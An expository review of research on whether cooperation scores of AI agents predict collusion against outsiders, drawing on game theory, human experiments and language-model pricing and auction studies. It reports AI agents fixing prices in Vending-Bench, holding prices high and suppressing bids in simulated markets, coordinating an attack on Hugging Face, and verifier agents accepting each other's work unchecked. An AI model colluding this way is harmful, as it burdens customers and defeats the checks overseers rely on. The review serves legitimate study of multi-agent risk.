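# Does cooperativeness in AI agents predict collusion against third parties?

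## What cooperation scores measure and what counts as collusion

Researchers often measure how cooperative an AI agent is by having it play a simple game with a partner. The agent's score is how often it picks the move that benefits the partner but lowers or risks its own payoff. Most of these agents are large language models that buy and sell, negotiate, or share a job with other agents on someone's behalf. A high score is usually considered good, since agents that work well together waste less effort on fighting. But agents also need to cooperate to collude, which means acting jointly to benefit themselves at the expense of someone outside the arrangement, as two shops do when they agree to charge their customers more. Are agents with high scores more likely to collude?

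Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, has language models run vending machines. In one version, several models compete at the same location, which normally leads to price wars. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, agreed to coordinate prices with its competitors and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Before agreeing, it considered in its written reasoning whether the deal was collusion that someone might report, and decided that the simulation's rules allowed it. Each seller gave up the chance to take the others' customers and relied on them to do the same. A cooperation test rewards this behavior, but here it made buyers pay more.

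Futurism reported that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.6, also formed a price-fixing cartel in the simulation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, and Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate.

One model that is both cooperative and collusive proves little, and some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which groups of three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. In another Anthropic experiment, agents in a repeated cooperation game all defected at the same time and ruined their own rewards. Anthropic gives no cooperation rates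 for the agents in the pricing game, so these results don't clearly show that poor cooperators can collude well, but they are a reason not to generalise from Opus 4.6.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the cooperation rate

Most cooperation scores are based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs Affonso used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), so two players who reason this way each get 1 point when they could have had 3.

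Other payoffs can also make a prisoner's dilemma, and Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) state the general conditions in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, *R* from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection and *S* from cooperating with a defector. For repeated play, researchers add the condition 2*R* > *T* + *S*, which makes steady cooperation (3 + 3 = 6) better for the pair than taking turns exploiting each other (5 + 0 = 5).

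In a single round, a player who cares only about points should defect. Over many rounds, a partner can respond to a defection by withdrawing cooperation later, so cooperating can earn even this player more points. In theory, a known last round undermines this incentive. If round ten is the last, nobody can punish a defection there, so a calculating player defects. That removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round. But by Affonso's account of the experimental literature, 10 to 20% of human players typically still cooperate in the final round.

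To measure a language model's cooperation rate, a researcher describes the game in text. Affonso's prompts give the model the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the moves so far, then have it choose a move. The moves have arbitrary names such as Option J and Option F. A program extracts the choice from the reply, adds both players' moves to the history, and starts the next round. The partner may be another model, a copy of the same one, or a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move. The cooperation rate is the number of cooperative choices divided by the total number of choices.

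Prompts vary between studies. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) labelled the moves blue and yellow, set the payoffs at 4, 3, 1 and 0, ran 100 rounds, and told the model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. Its cooperation rates and Affonso's hardly measure the same thing.

Even within one set-up, Affonso found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The usual figure for people is about 37%, but it comes from one-shot games, while the models played repeated ones.

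The average also combines quite different ways of playing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through round nine, and dropped to zero in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini's pattern looks like cooperation for the sake of later rounds. Claude's might reflect a preference for cooperation itself, or, as Affonso concedes, the model may not reason backward from the last round in this kind of decision. Models that cooperated around 70% of the time did not demand less than others in bargaining games, so a high cooperation rate does not mean that a model is accommodating in general.

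Han and colleagues had five commercial models play copies of themselves in 10,000 ten-round games and multiplied all the payoffs by constants between 0.01 and 1,000. In theory, this matters no more than counting in cents instead of dollars. But cooperation rates shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and the shifts depended on the language of the prompt. At the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Han and colleagues therefore warn against treating cooperation measures as fixed traits of a model. Moving from a ten-round game to a market is a much bigger change than rescaling payoffs, and any prediction of market behavior from cooperation in the game has to account for that.

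### Adding someone who is not in the game

The choices in a prisoner's dilemma can harm only the two players. To represent a cartel's customers, one can add an outsider who makes no choices and loses an amount *L* each time a player cooperates.

| Insiders' moves | Insiders' payoffs | Outsider's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | −2*L* | 6 − 2*L* |
| One cooperates | 0 and 5 | −*L* | 5 − *L* |
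| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation yields a total of 6 − 2*L*, compared with 2 for mutual defection, so it lowers total welfare when *L* exceeds 2. If *L* = 3, two perfect cooperators together earn 4 points more than two defectors would, but their cooperation makes the outsider lose 6.

Changing *L* does not change the insiders' own payoffs or the score. An agent that always cooperates scores 100% whether *L* is zero or ten. Much of the cooperation that people praise has an *L* of zero or below. For example, two agents that fix a fault in shared software help everyone who uses it. A cartel has a large positive *L*. The standard test cannot distinguish these cases because its prompt never mentions outsiders, so a model cannot hold back for their sake. A different test, with *L* stated in the prompt, could reveal how much weight an agent puts on outsiders' payoffs.

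### Price competition and the collusion index

Most experiments on collusion between AI agents use a market instead of the bare dilemma. The usual model is Bertrand competition, in which sellers set their prices at the same time and buyers then decide where to buy. The competitive price and the monopoly price serve as reference points, and *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) treats them as the lower and upper bounds for rational sellers. The competitive price is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit.

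Suppose two sellers offer similar drinks that cost them 1 each to supply, and 1,000 potential buyers each choose one drink, the other, or neither. Let the share of buyers who choose seller *i* be

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices. A seller who charges more loses some buyers to the rival and some to going without. The competitive price then works out at about 1.47 and the monopoly price at about 1.93. If both charge 1.47, each earns 223. If both charge 1.93, each earns 337. But a seller who drops to 1.47 while the other stays at 1.93 earns 368 and leaves the other with 118. In order of size, 368, 337, 223 and 118 are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and the high price is the cooperative move.

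The buyers are the outsiders in this market. When both sellers raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.93, their combined profit rises by about 230. More than 200 of the 1,000 buyers stop buying, and total consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a purchase beyond what they pay for it, falls by about 390. The buyers lose more than the sellers gain, so the higher prices reduce total welfare.

The collusion index puts the outcome on a scale. It is the sellers' profit above the competitive level, as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit:

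$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{actual profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}$$

An index of 0 means competition and 1 means full monopoly. If both sellers in the example settle on 1.70, halfway between the two reference prices, each earns 304 and the index is (304 − 223) / (337 − 223), or 0.71. Half the price rise brings in 71% of the extra profit, so it matters whether an experiment reports prices or profits. If prices rise above the monopoly level, buyers pay more but the sellers' joint profit falls, and the index falls with it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) ran two language-model sellers against each other for 300 rounds at a time and found prices above the competitive level with both of its prompts. With one prompt, prices sometimes rose above the monopoly level too.

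### Rival definitions of collusion

The same conduct can be called cooperation or collusion. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making by language models, says that two sellers "collude" when they set prices above the competitive level. *Shall We Team Up* (2024) uses "spontaneous cooperation" to describe two language-model firms whose prices stay close together, between the competitive price and the cartel price. If the two terms overlap this much, a claim that cooperativeness predicts collusion could be true by definition.

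Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a stricter approach, which goes by payoffs. Take two ways in which all the players might play a game, π and π′, and write *U* for a player's payoff. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π, for a group *C* of at least two colluders against a group *V* of at least one victim, if

$$U^j(\pi')>U^j(\pi)\ \text{for every } j\in C \quad\text{and}\quad U^i(\pi')<U^i(\pi)\ \text{for every } i\in V.$$

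It is *strongly collusive* if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, so that no player could gain by unilaterally departing from either. Common definitions also require a secret agreement and an intention to work together. Foxabbott and colleagues drop both requirements. They argue that the harm exists with or without secrecy, and they do not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

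Under this definition, mutual cooperation in the dilemma with an outsider is weakly collusive relative to mutual defection whenever *L* is above zero, because each insider gets 3 instead of 1 and the outsider loses 2*L*. Total welfare falls only when *L* exceeds 2. At *L* = 1, the insiders collude, but the three parties' combined payoff still rises from 2 to 4. This collusion is not strong in a single round, because either insider would gain by defecting, but it can be strong in a repeated game without a known end.

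A definition based on payoffs also requires colluders to succeed. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market with five sellers who valued one lot of metal at $80 and five buyers who valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90. They define collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party, and they look for it in signs of coordination and in prices above $90. Sellers who could message each other coordinated more and asked for more than $90 on average. Yet their total profit was about 451 per session, compared with 613 for sellers who could not. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the drop may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. By the payoff definition, these sellers tried to collude and failed.

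Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, argue that payoffs are the wrong test for collusion. Nobody knows whether a language model has coherent preferences, they say, so an external party such as the platform's operator should decide which actions count as harmful. They cite a recent incident in which agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face but weren't obviously better off afterward. They also require communication, without which they consider agents to be merely coordinating or cooperating. This requirement is closer to Foxabbott and colleagues' definition than it sounds, because Rose and colleagues count observing another agent's past actions as communication. Anthropic's sellers, who matched prices through a public board, could therefore qualify under either definition.

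They would less easily meet the definition of collusion in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which requires agents to coordinate secretly and in ways that depart from the system designer's intended rules. A public board is not secret, and Claude Opus 4.8 went ahead in Vending-Bench because it read the rules as allowing price coordination. The drinks cost 34% more whether or not the coordination meets this definition.

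Other researchers measure what agents do before the outcome. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, separately measure whether a model accepts a secret advantage over other players and what it then does with that advantage. *Colosseum* (2026) compares what agents write to each other with what they do, finds that the two can differ, and distinguishes direct, hidden and attempted collusion. A model could therefore appear collusive on one measure but not on another.

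The payoff definition is the best fit for a question about harm to outsiders. It covers tacit collusion, which sellers sustain by watching and reacting to each other without communicating, and it works outside markets. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies pairs of agents that should verify each other's work but instead accept it unverified, under a reward that favours acceptance. No price is involved, and the loss falls on whoever relies on the check. However, the definition can also include accidents. Two sellers who both overestimate their costs may both raise prices and profit without acting jointly. The definition therefore needs to require joint action, meaning that each insider's conduct depends on the other's, and experimenters need some way to check for that dependence.

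*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up a market as typically illegal collusion. Sellers who arrive at the same high price merely by watching one another generally don't break cartel law, though their customers pay just as much.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

To test whether higher-scoring agents collude more, a researcher has to look for a correlation across many models. Each model needs both a cooperation score and a record in some setting where an outsider can lose, and Claude Opus 4.6 provides only one data point.

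Testing whether raising an agent's cooperativeness raises its collusion requires an experiment that changes one agent's cooperativeness, by training or by prompt, and holds everything else fixed. A correlation is not enough because, for instance, skill at planning ahead might lead a model both to cooperate in repeated games and to keep prices high. Training that model to be more cooperative might then leave its prices unchanged.

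A cooperation score may not help predict collusion if the forecaster already knows the agents' incentives and instructions. For example, if almost every agent told to maximise profit ends up charging a high price, a forecaster who knows about that instruction hardly needs the score, even if it measures cooperativeness accurately.

There are three views on whether a high cooperation score predicts collusion. The first is that collusion is simply cooperation that harms an outsider, so a high score is a warning sign. The second is that a high score is a sign of care for others, which should extend to outsiders and make the agent less willing to harm them. The third is that the score is weak evidence either way, because incentives, learning and instructions can lead agents to collude even if they have no cooperative disposition.

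## The view that cooperation and collusion are one behaviour

Reciprocal punishment means cooperating while the partner does and stopping after a defection. It can keep even two selfish players cooperating. Cartels rely on it too, since a seller keeps its price high because a cut would start a price war. If the same skill sustains both, a high score in the prisoner's dilemma is a warning that the agent already has the skill to fix prices.

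### Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the discount factor

Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, is one form of reciprocal punishment. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton, used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show that this kind of reciprocity can get started among players who don't cooperate, do well against many other strategies, and resist displacement once common. Under grim trigger, a harsher form, a player cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects forever.

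Grim trigger makes it easy to work out when cooperation pays. *T*, *R* and *P* are again the payoffs from defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), from mutual cooperation and from mutual defection. Write δ for the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Suppose the game has no known last round and the partner uses grim trigger. A player who always cooperates gets

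$$R+\delta R+\delta^2R+\dots=\frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

A player who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round:

$$T+\delta P+\delta^2P+\dots=T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating pays at least as well when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, and rearranging gives

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At exactly 0.5, cooperating and defecting are each worth 6 points in total. The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round, so a player who doesn't mind waiting would cooperate even if a coin toss after each round decided whether the game continued.

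With these payoffs, tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if the players are more patient, because a defector can restore mutual cooperation after one round of retaliation. The defector earns 5 points in the first round and 0 in the second, when it cooperates and its partner retaliates. Steady cooperation would have earned 3 + 3δ over those two rounds, which is at least 5 only if δ is at least two thirds.

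*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) generalised the grim-trigger argument. In a supergame, the same players play a game repeatedly. Under Friedman's strategy, they return to the one-shot equilibrium for good after any deviation. If the players are patient enough, this threat can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the one-shot equilibrium does.

The folk theorem goes further. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version in which carrying out a punishment is always in the punisher's own interest. For two sufficiently patient players, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. In the dilemma above, that lowest payoff is 1, since a player can always defect. Fudenberg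 and Maskin also give a prisoner's dilemma in which the players defect in every round of every equilibrium when δ is below one half, but steady cooperation and many other patterns become possible as soon as δ reaches one half.

The outsider's loss *L* does not appear in this analysis. The outsider has no move and cannot retaliate, so the loss doesn't affect what the insiders can sustain.

### The threshold for a cartel

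The same formula applies to the two drink sellers with 1,000 potential buyers. Each seller earns 337.5 at the monopoly price (*R*) and 222.9 at the competitive price (*P*). The temptation is the most one seller can earn by undercutting while the other stays at the monopoly price (1.925 before rounding).

Dropping all the way to the competitive price sacrifices too much margin. The best undercut is about 1.66. In the demand formula, the undercutter's term is then *e*^((2 − 1.66)/0.25) = 3.90, the rival's is *e*^((2 − 1.925)/0.25) = 1.35, and going without counts as 1. The undercutter's share is 3.90/(3.90 + 1.35 + 1) = 0.624. That is about 624 buyers at a profit of 0.66 each, or 411.7 in total. So the threshold is

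$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{411.7-337.5}{411.7-222.9}=\frac{74.2}{188.8}\approx0.39$$

This threshold is lower than the 0.5 for the dilemma, so two grim-trigger players who are patient enough to cooperate in the dilemma are also patient enough to hold the monopoly price in this market. A cartel that sets a lower price needs even less patience. If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 304.2, a seller who undercuts optimally earns 321.4, and the threshold falls to about 0.17.

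Real sellers easily meet these thresholds. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.91 if it sets prices once a year, and 0.9997 if it sets them daily. Collusion is harder with more sellers, but they are still patient enough for it. In the simplest case, *n* sellers offer identical goods, a seller who undercuts the others even slightly captures the whole market, and competition drives profits to zero. The threshold is then 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

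### Catching the price-cutter

If nearly every firm is patient enough to collude, something other than impatience must stop cartels. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that the few sellers in a concentrated industry want to collude, and saw the difficulty as policing the agreement. A member who can cut prices secretly earns more than one who complies. Stigler argued that if the others are slow to notice, the cartel has to keep its price close to the competitive level so that members gain little by cheating.

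The formula can include this delay. If a price cut goes unnoticed and earns the higher profit for *k* rounds, the condition becomes

$$\delta^k\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

For the drink sellers, a five-round delay raises the threshold from 0.39 to 0.83, and a thirty-round delay raises it to 0.97.

Stigler also estimated how likely a rival is to discover secret discounts. If the rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each customer's discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one when 100 customers get the discount, and it is almost certain to hear when 1,000 do. Stigler therefore expected cartels to work better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. He also expected them to work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, since every bidder then learns what the others offered.

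In a standard cooperation test, each player learns the other's move after every round. Anthropic's sellers, which matched prices to the penny, could likewise see one another's prices on a public listings board. Agents that can read one another's prices at any moment hardly face Stigler's problem of detecting secret price cuts by other members of a cartel.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that can't see one another's output, only the market price, which also moves with random demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then compete for a fixed period before restricting output again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because without that threat each firm would profit from overproducing.

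A price war is therefore not proof that a cartel has failed. Similarly, in a game where players can misread each other's moves, an agent that consistently reciprocates will sometimes retaliate. This lowers its cooperation rate without making it any worse at colluding.

### Language-model sellers and the fear of a price war

The theory shows that calculating players could use the same strategy in both games. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer study what language models do. They treat the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a pricing game with only two possible prices, while their own experiment lets sellers choose any price.

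The researchers placed two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a market with the demand formula used above. In each round, an agent received its unit cost, both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous round. It then wrote new plans and set a price. The agents could not send messages. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but did not give them the demand formula, suggest retaliation, or say that the rival was a machine.

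The two prompts differed by a few lines. The "profit prompt" repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged riskier experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran 21 markets with each prompt. Over the last 50 rounds, prices with the undercutting prompt averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher and profits came close to the monopoly level.

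In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. The average profit corresponds to a collusion index of 0.43, whereas two sellers both charging 1.79 would reach about 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied widely between sellers or between markets.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents given the profit prompt. Because an agent's written reasons may not be what drives its price, the researchers also tested the effect of changing them. They returned the markets to early rounds, erased an agent's insights, replaced its plans with a sentence such as a warning that drastic price drops risk a price war, and let it set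 a price again.

Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was larger in markets with the undercutting prompt (0.058) than with the profit prompt (0.020), perhaps because agents with the profit prompt were already avoiding price wars. When the researchers erased the insights in the same way but inserted a plan to undercut, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the plan evidently matters, not just the erasure. Concern about price wars is one cause of the high prices.

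It is less clear that the agents punish each other enough to justify that concern. The researchers also estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the profit prompt, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. Because agents also tend to stay near their own last price, a lasting 10-cent cut would eventually lead the agent to cut its price by about 2 cents. With the undercutting prompt, the agent's cut in the next round was only about a fifth of a cent.

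These responses are much weaker than grim trigger. Suppose both drink sellers start at the monopoly price and one permanently drops its price to 1.66. If the other responds only as strongly as the profit-prompt estimate implies, its price falls to about 1.87, and undercutting remains profitable, earning the first seller about 392 a round instead of 337. The estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and agents might react more sharply to a large cut. But another experiment also suggests that undercutting would be profitable. When Fish and colleagues paired a profit-prompt seller with an undercutting-prompt seller, the profit-prompt seller charged less than it did against another profit-prompt seller, but the undercutter still made more money. The agents behaved as if they expected undercutting to start a price war, though their rivals might not have responded that way.

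In theory, impatient sellers should find it harder to collude. To test this, the researchers changed the undercutting prompt to say that sooner profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price across 12 markets was 1.685, practically the same as before. This is at most weak evidence against the theory, because the instruction did not say how strongly to discount, and any ordinary rate leaves the discount factor far above 0.39. Oddly, the instruction also made the agents' plans mention price wars 1.7 times as often.

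The agents also held down bids in auctions, where the seller is the outsider. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item they valued equally, so competition should push their bids up to its full value. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

### Encouraging rivals to cooperate

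*Shall We Team Up*, by Wu, Peng and colleagues, applies the term "spontaneous cooperation" to the pricing of two GPT-4 firms, as well as to players converging on a number in a guessing game and people sharing information in an evacuation. In the pricing game, the competitive price was 6 and the cartel price was 8. Firms that could not communicate settled near 7 by round 400. Firms that could communicate made price agreements within the first 30 rounds and ended up close to 8. When the researchers stopped the communication after round 400, prices fell to between 7 and 8.

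In one variant, the researchers encouraged the firms to cooperate. The firms then reached the cartel price sooner, and their prices fluctuated less. This variant directly tested whether making agents more cooperative makes them collude more, and found that it did. But the firms could usefully cooperate only on price, so encouraging them to cooperate came close to asking them to collude. The result is weaker evidence about an agent that learned to be cooperative somewhere else. The researchers also ran each setting only five times, with one family of models.

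*Shall We Team Up* counts cooperation as spontaneous only if agents adopt it because they realise it benefits them, which excludes cooperation that comes from training a model to align with human values. The paper therefore groups collusion with self-interested cooperation, and leaves open whether a model that cooperates out of concern for others would also collude.

### Punishment in support of harmful cooperation

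An experiment with people suggests that reciprocators often enforce cooperation without checking whether it does any good. The warning would be weaker if they did check. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues changed a standard public-goods game, in which group members decide how much to pay into a common account. Normally the account multiplies contributions enough for the group to gain. Here, each dollar returned only 80 cents, split equally among the four members, so the contributor lost a net 80 cents, the other three gained 20 cents each, and the group lost 20 cents overall.

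Each group played 20 rounds, and a member could contribute up to 20 units per round. In half the groups, members could also punish someone by paying one unit to take three units away from them. The average contribution was 0.7 units without punishment and 3.4 with it. Each unit contributed meant a loss of 0.2 units, so the extra 2.7 units per round left every member about 10.8 units worse off over the game, before counting what they spent on punishing.

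Revenge explains little of this. Players never learned who had punished them, and most said they punished for fairness or to raise contributions. Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions to 115 other people and paid them for guessing the most common rating of how appropriate each contribution was. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. People apparently followed a rule that everyone should contribute, without considering whether contributing helped the group.

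Everyone who lost money in this game was a player who could punish others, so the result is not collusion in the sense used here. It shows that people will enforce cooperation that does more harm than good, and an agent trained on human behavior might learn to do the same, but it doesn't show that people would enforce cooperation against a visible victim outside the group. The effect was also limited, since people contributed only about a sixth of what they could even with punishment.

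### From being able to collude to colluding

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a research field devoted to helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. A successful cartel also improves the joint welfare of its members. The paper warns that greater skill at cooperation can harm those whom the cooperators exclude, and can undermine competition that benefits society. Its examples include students who share answers in an exam and firms that coordinate on prices. It also points out that cooperation often depends on punishment, so it may be hard to train an agent to cooperate without also training it to coerce.

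*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes collusion as an antisocial form of cooperation between firms, and infers that whatever makes cooperation hard for machines also makes collusion hard. It considered collusion by AI systems unlikely to be feasible yet, but noted that research on cooperative AI could change this. Sellers run by language models have since reached high prices within 300 rounds, without any training for the task.

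Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to be good on balance. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. They also argue that gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them, and that large, inclusive forms of cooperation seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones. These arguments are about the total effect of many interactions, and a particular market can easily be an exception, as the drinks market is. If buyers also had capable agents, they might organise against the sellers, but an outsider who has no way to act can't use better cooperative skills.

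Dafoe and colleagues are also writing about competence, meaning what an agent is able to do. This matters because the main reply to the first view is that a shared mechanism shows that reciprocators *can* collude, but not that they *will* when they see that an outsider is being harmed. The folk theorem doesn't show this either, because it allows so many outcomes. The textbook chapter *Supergames* notes that the theorem gives no guidance on which equilibrium the players will choose. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated dilemma, and the competitive price is an equilibrium of the repeated market.

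The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.39 also assume that players care only about their own payoffs. A player who minds the outsider's loss gains less from mutual cooperation than the 3 points in the table, and may prefer to defect however patient it is. A cooperation rate from the standard test can't distinguish between these two kinds of player. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round, when its partner could no longer punish a defection, but it still formed a cartel in Vending-Bench.

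The pricing experiments don't settle the matter either, because the agents' instructions concerned the seller's profit and did not mention what high prices do to buyers. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 raised the issue anyway when Fish and colleagues, before choosing GPT-4, tested several models as a seller without competitors. Two of its three runs ended early because it refused ten times in a row to set a price. In one refusal, it wrote that its advice could "take advantage of consumers".

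## The view that a prosocial agent spares outsiders

A more hopeful view of cooperation scores is that cooperative agents in general should share Claude 2.1's concern for consumers. On this view, agents cooperate because they are prosocial, meaning they give some weight to other parties' payoffs as an end in itself, so they should also care how a cartel affects its customers. The best evidence comes from people, who tend to be generous in one game if they are generous in another.

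### The cooperative phenotype

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found in 2014 that Americans who cooperated in one economic game tended to cooperate in others, a disposition they called the "cooperative phenotype". In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017), Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög looked for the same pattern among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

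The Norwegians belonged to a national survey panel and played for real money. In the dictator game, one person decided how much of 2,000 kroner to share with a stranger, who had no say. In the public goods game, each member of a group of three could contribute up to 1,000 kroner. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 800 kroner each if both cooperated and 400 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 1,200.

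| Games | People who played both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator and public goods | 605 | 0.22 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and public goods | 456 | 0.13 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and dictator | 915 | 0.045 |

Among 1,101 people in the other three countries, choices in the dictator and public goods games had a correlation of 0.21. The disposition also lasted. Four months later, Norwegians who had given nothing in either game averaged about 30% on a measure of cooperation, compared with about 50% for those who had given part of their money. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* put each participant in ten situations, including tests of trust, fairness and free-riding, and also found that people behaved consistently.

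So the cluster is real but loose, since a correlation of 0.22 means that one choice accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. None of the Norwegian games had an outsider whom two players could harm by cooperating. The dictator game comes closest because the recipient has no move, but the dictator acts alone, so being kind to the recipient never means letting down a partner.

The dictator game is still the best measure here of how people treat someone who can't respond, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma hardly predicts how much people share in it. The correlation is 0.045, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is a problem for the hopeful view because many AI cooperation scores come from the prisoner's dilemma. Noise may explain some of the weakness, since people made a single yes-or-no choice in the dilemma, months after the dictator game. However,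 Reigstad and colleagues ran a second dictator game alongside the dilemma, with a threat of punishment for those who shared least. Sharing in that game had a correlation of 0.25 with sharing in the earlier dictator game and only 0.12 with cooperation in the dilemma.

*Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism* (2020) provides the best support for the view that a prosocial agent spares outsiders. Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues randomly assigned 4,846 online workers to a yellow or a purple team and asked how closely they identified with each team and with all the participants together. Later, each worker could share 40 cents with a stranger who had not taken part. Workers who gave more showed less preference for their own team and identified more with the whole group. The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in giving was associated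 with 0.06 standard deviations less favoritism and 0.14 more identification with the whole group.

The more generous workers were also slightly more willing to vote for the other team when it was ahead in the polls. Nobody earned anything if the vote deadlocked, so switching also protected the voter's own pay. All the players had a vote, so none was an outsider in the way a cartel's customers are. Mosleh and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found prosocial people to be more parochial, and one that found no connection.

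Prosocial behaviours also cluster in language models. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when a prompt called it generous and when it called it selfish in the dictator game. They then used a neutral prompt in other games and pushed the model's activity towards generosity or selfishness. In a trust game, where an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it, the model normally sent 16.4% of its funds. It sent 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed towards selfishness. Its contributions to a public good shifted in the same directions, while its answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed.

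This is stronger evidence of a common cause than a correlation is, but the cause may not be care for others. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer leaves both players with nothing. The push towards generosity made the model hold out for larger offers, but a responder who simply cared about the other player would accept smaller ones. A preference for equal splits fits both results better, and two sellers could satisfy that preference by sharing cartel profits equally.

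### Motives behind a cooperative move

A cooperative move doesn't show why an agent cooperated, and the agent's motive determines how it treats an outsider. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with a cooperating partner gives up 2 points, and the partner gets 3 instead of 0. An altruist does this if it values a point for its partner at least two thirds as much as a point for itself.

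When the outsider is back in the game, it loses *L* points from each cooperative move. An altruist who cares only about the partner cooperates however large *L* is. An altruist who values everyone's points as much as its own stops cooperating once *L* exceeds 1, because the combined loss of 2 + *L* is then greater than the partner's gain of 3. Both altruists score 100% when there is no outsider in the game.

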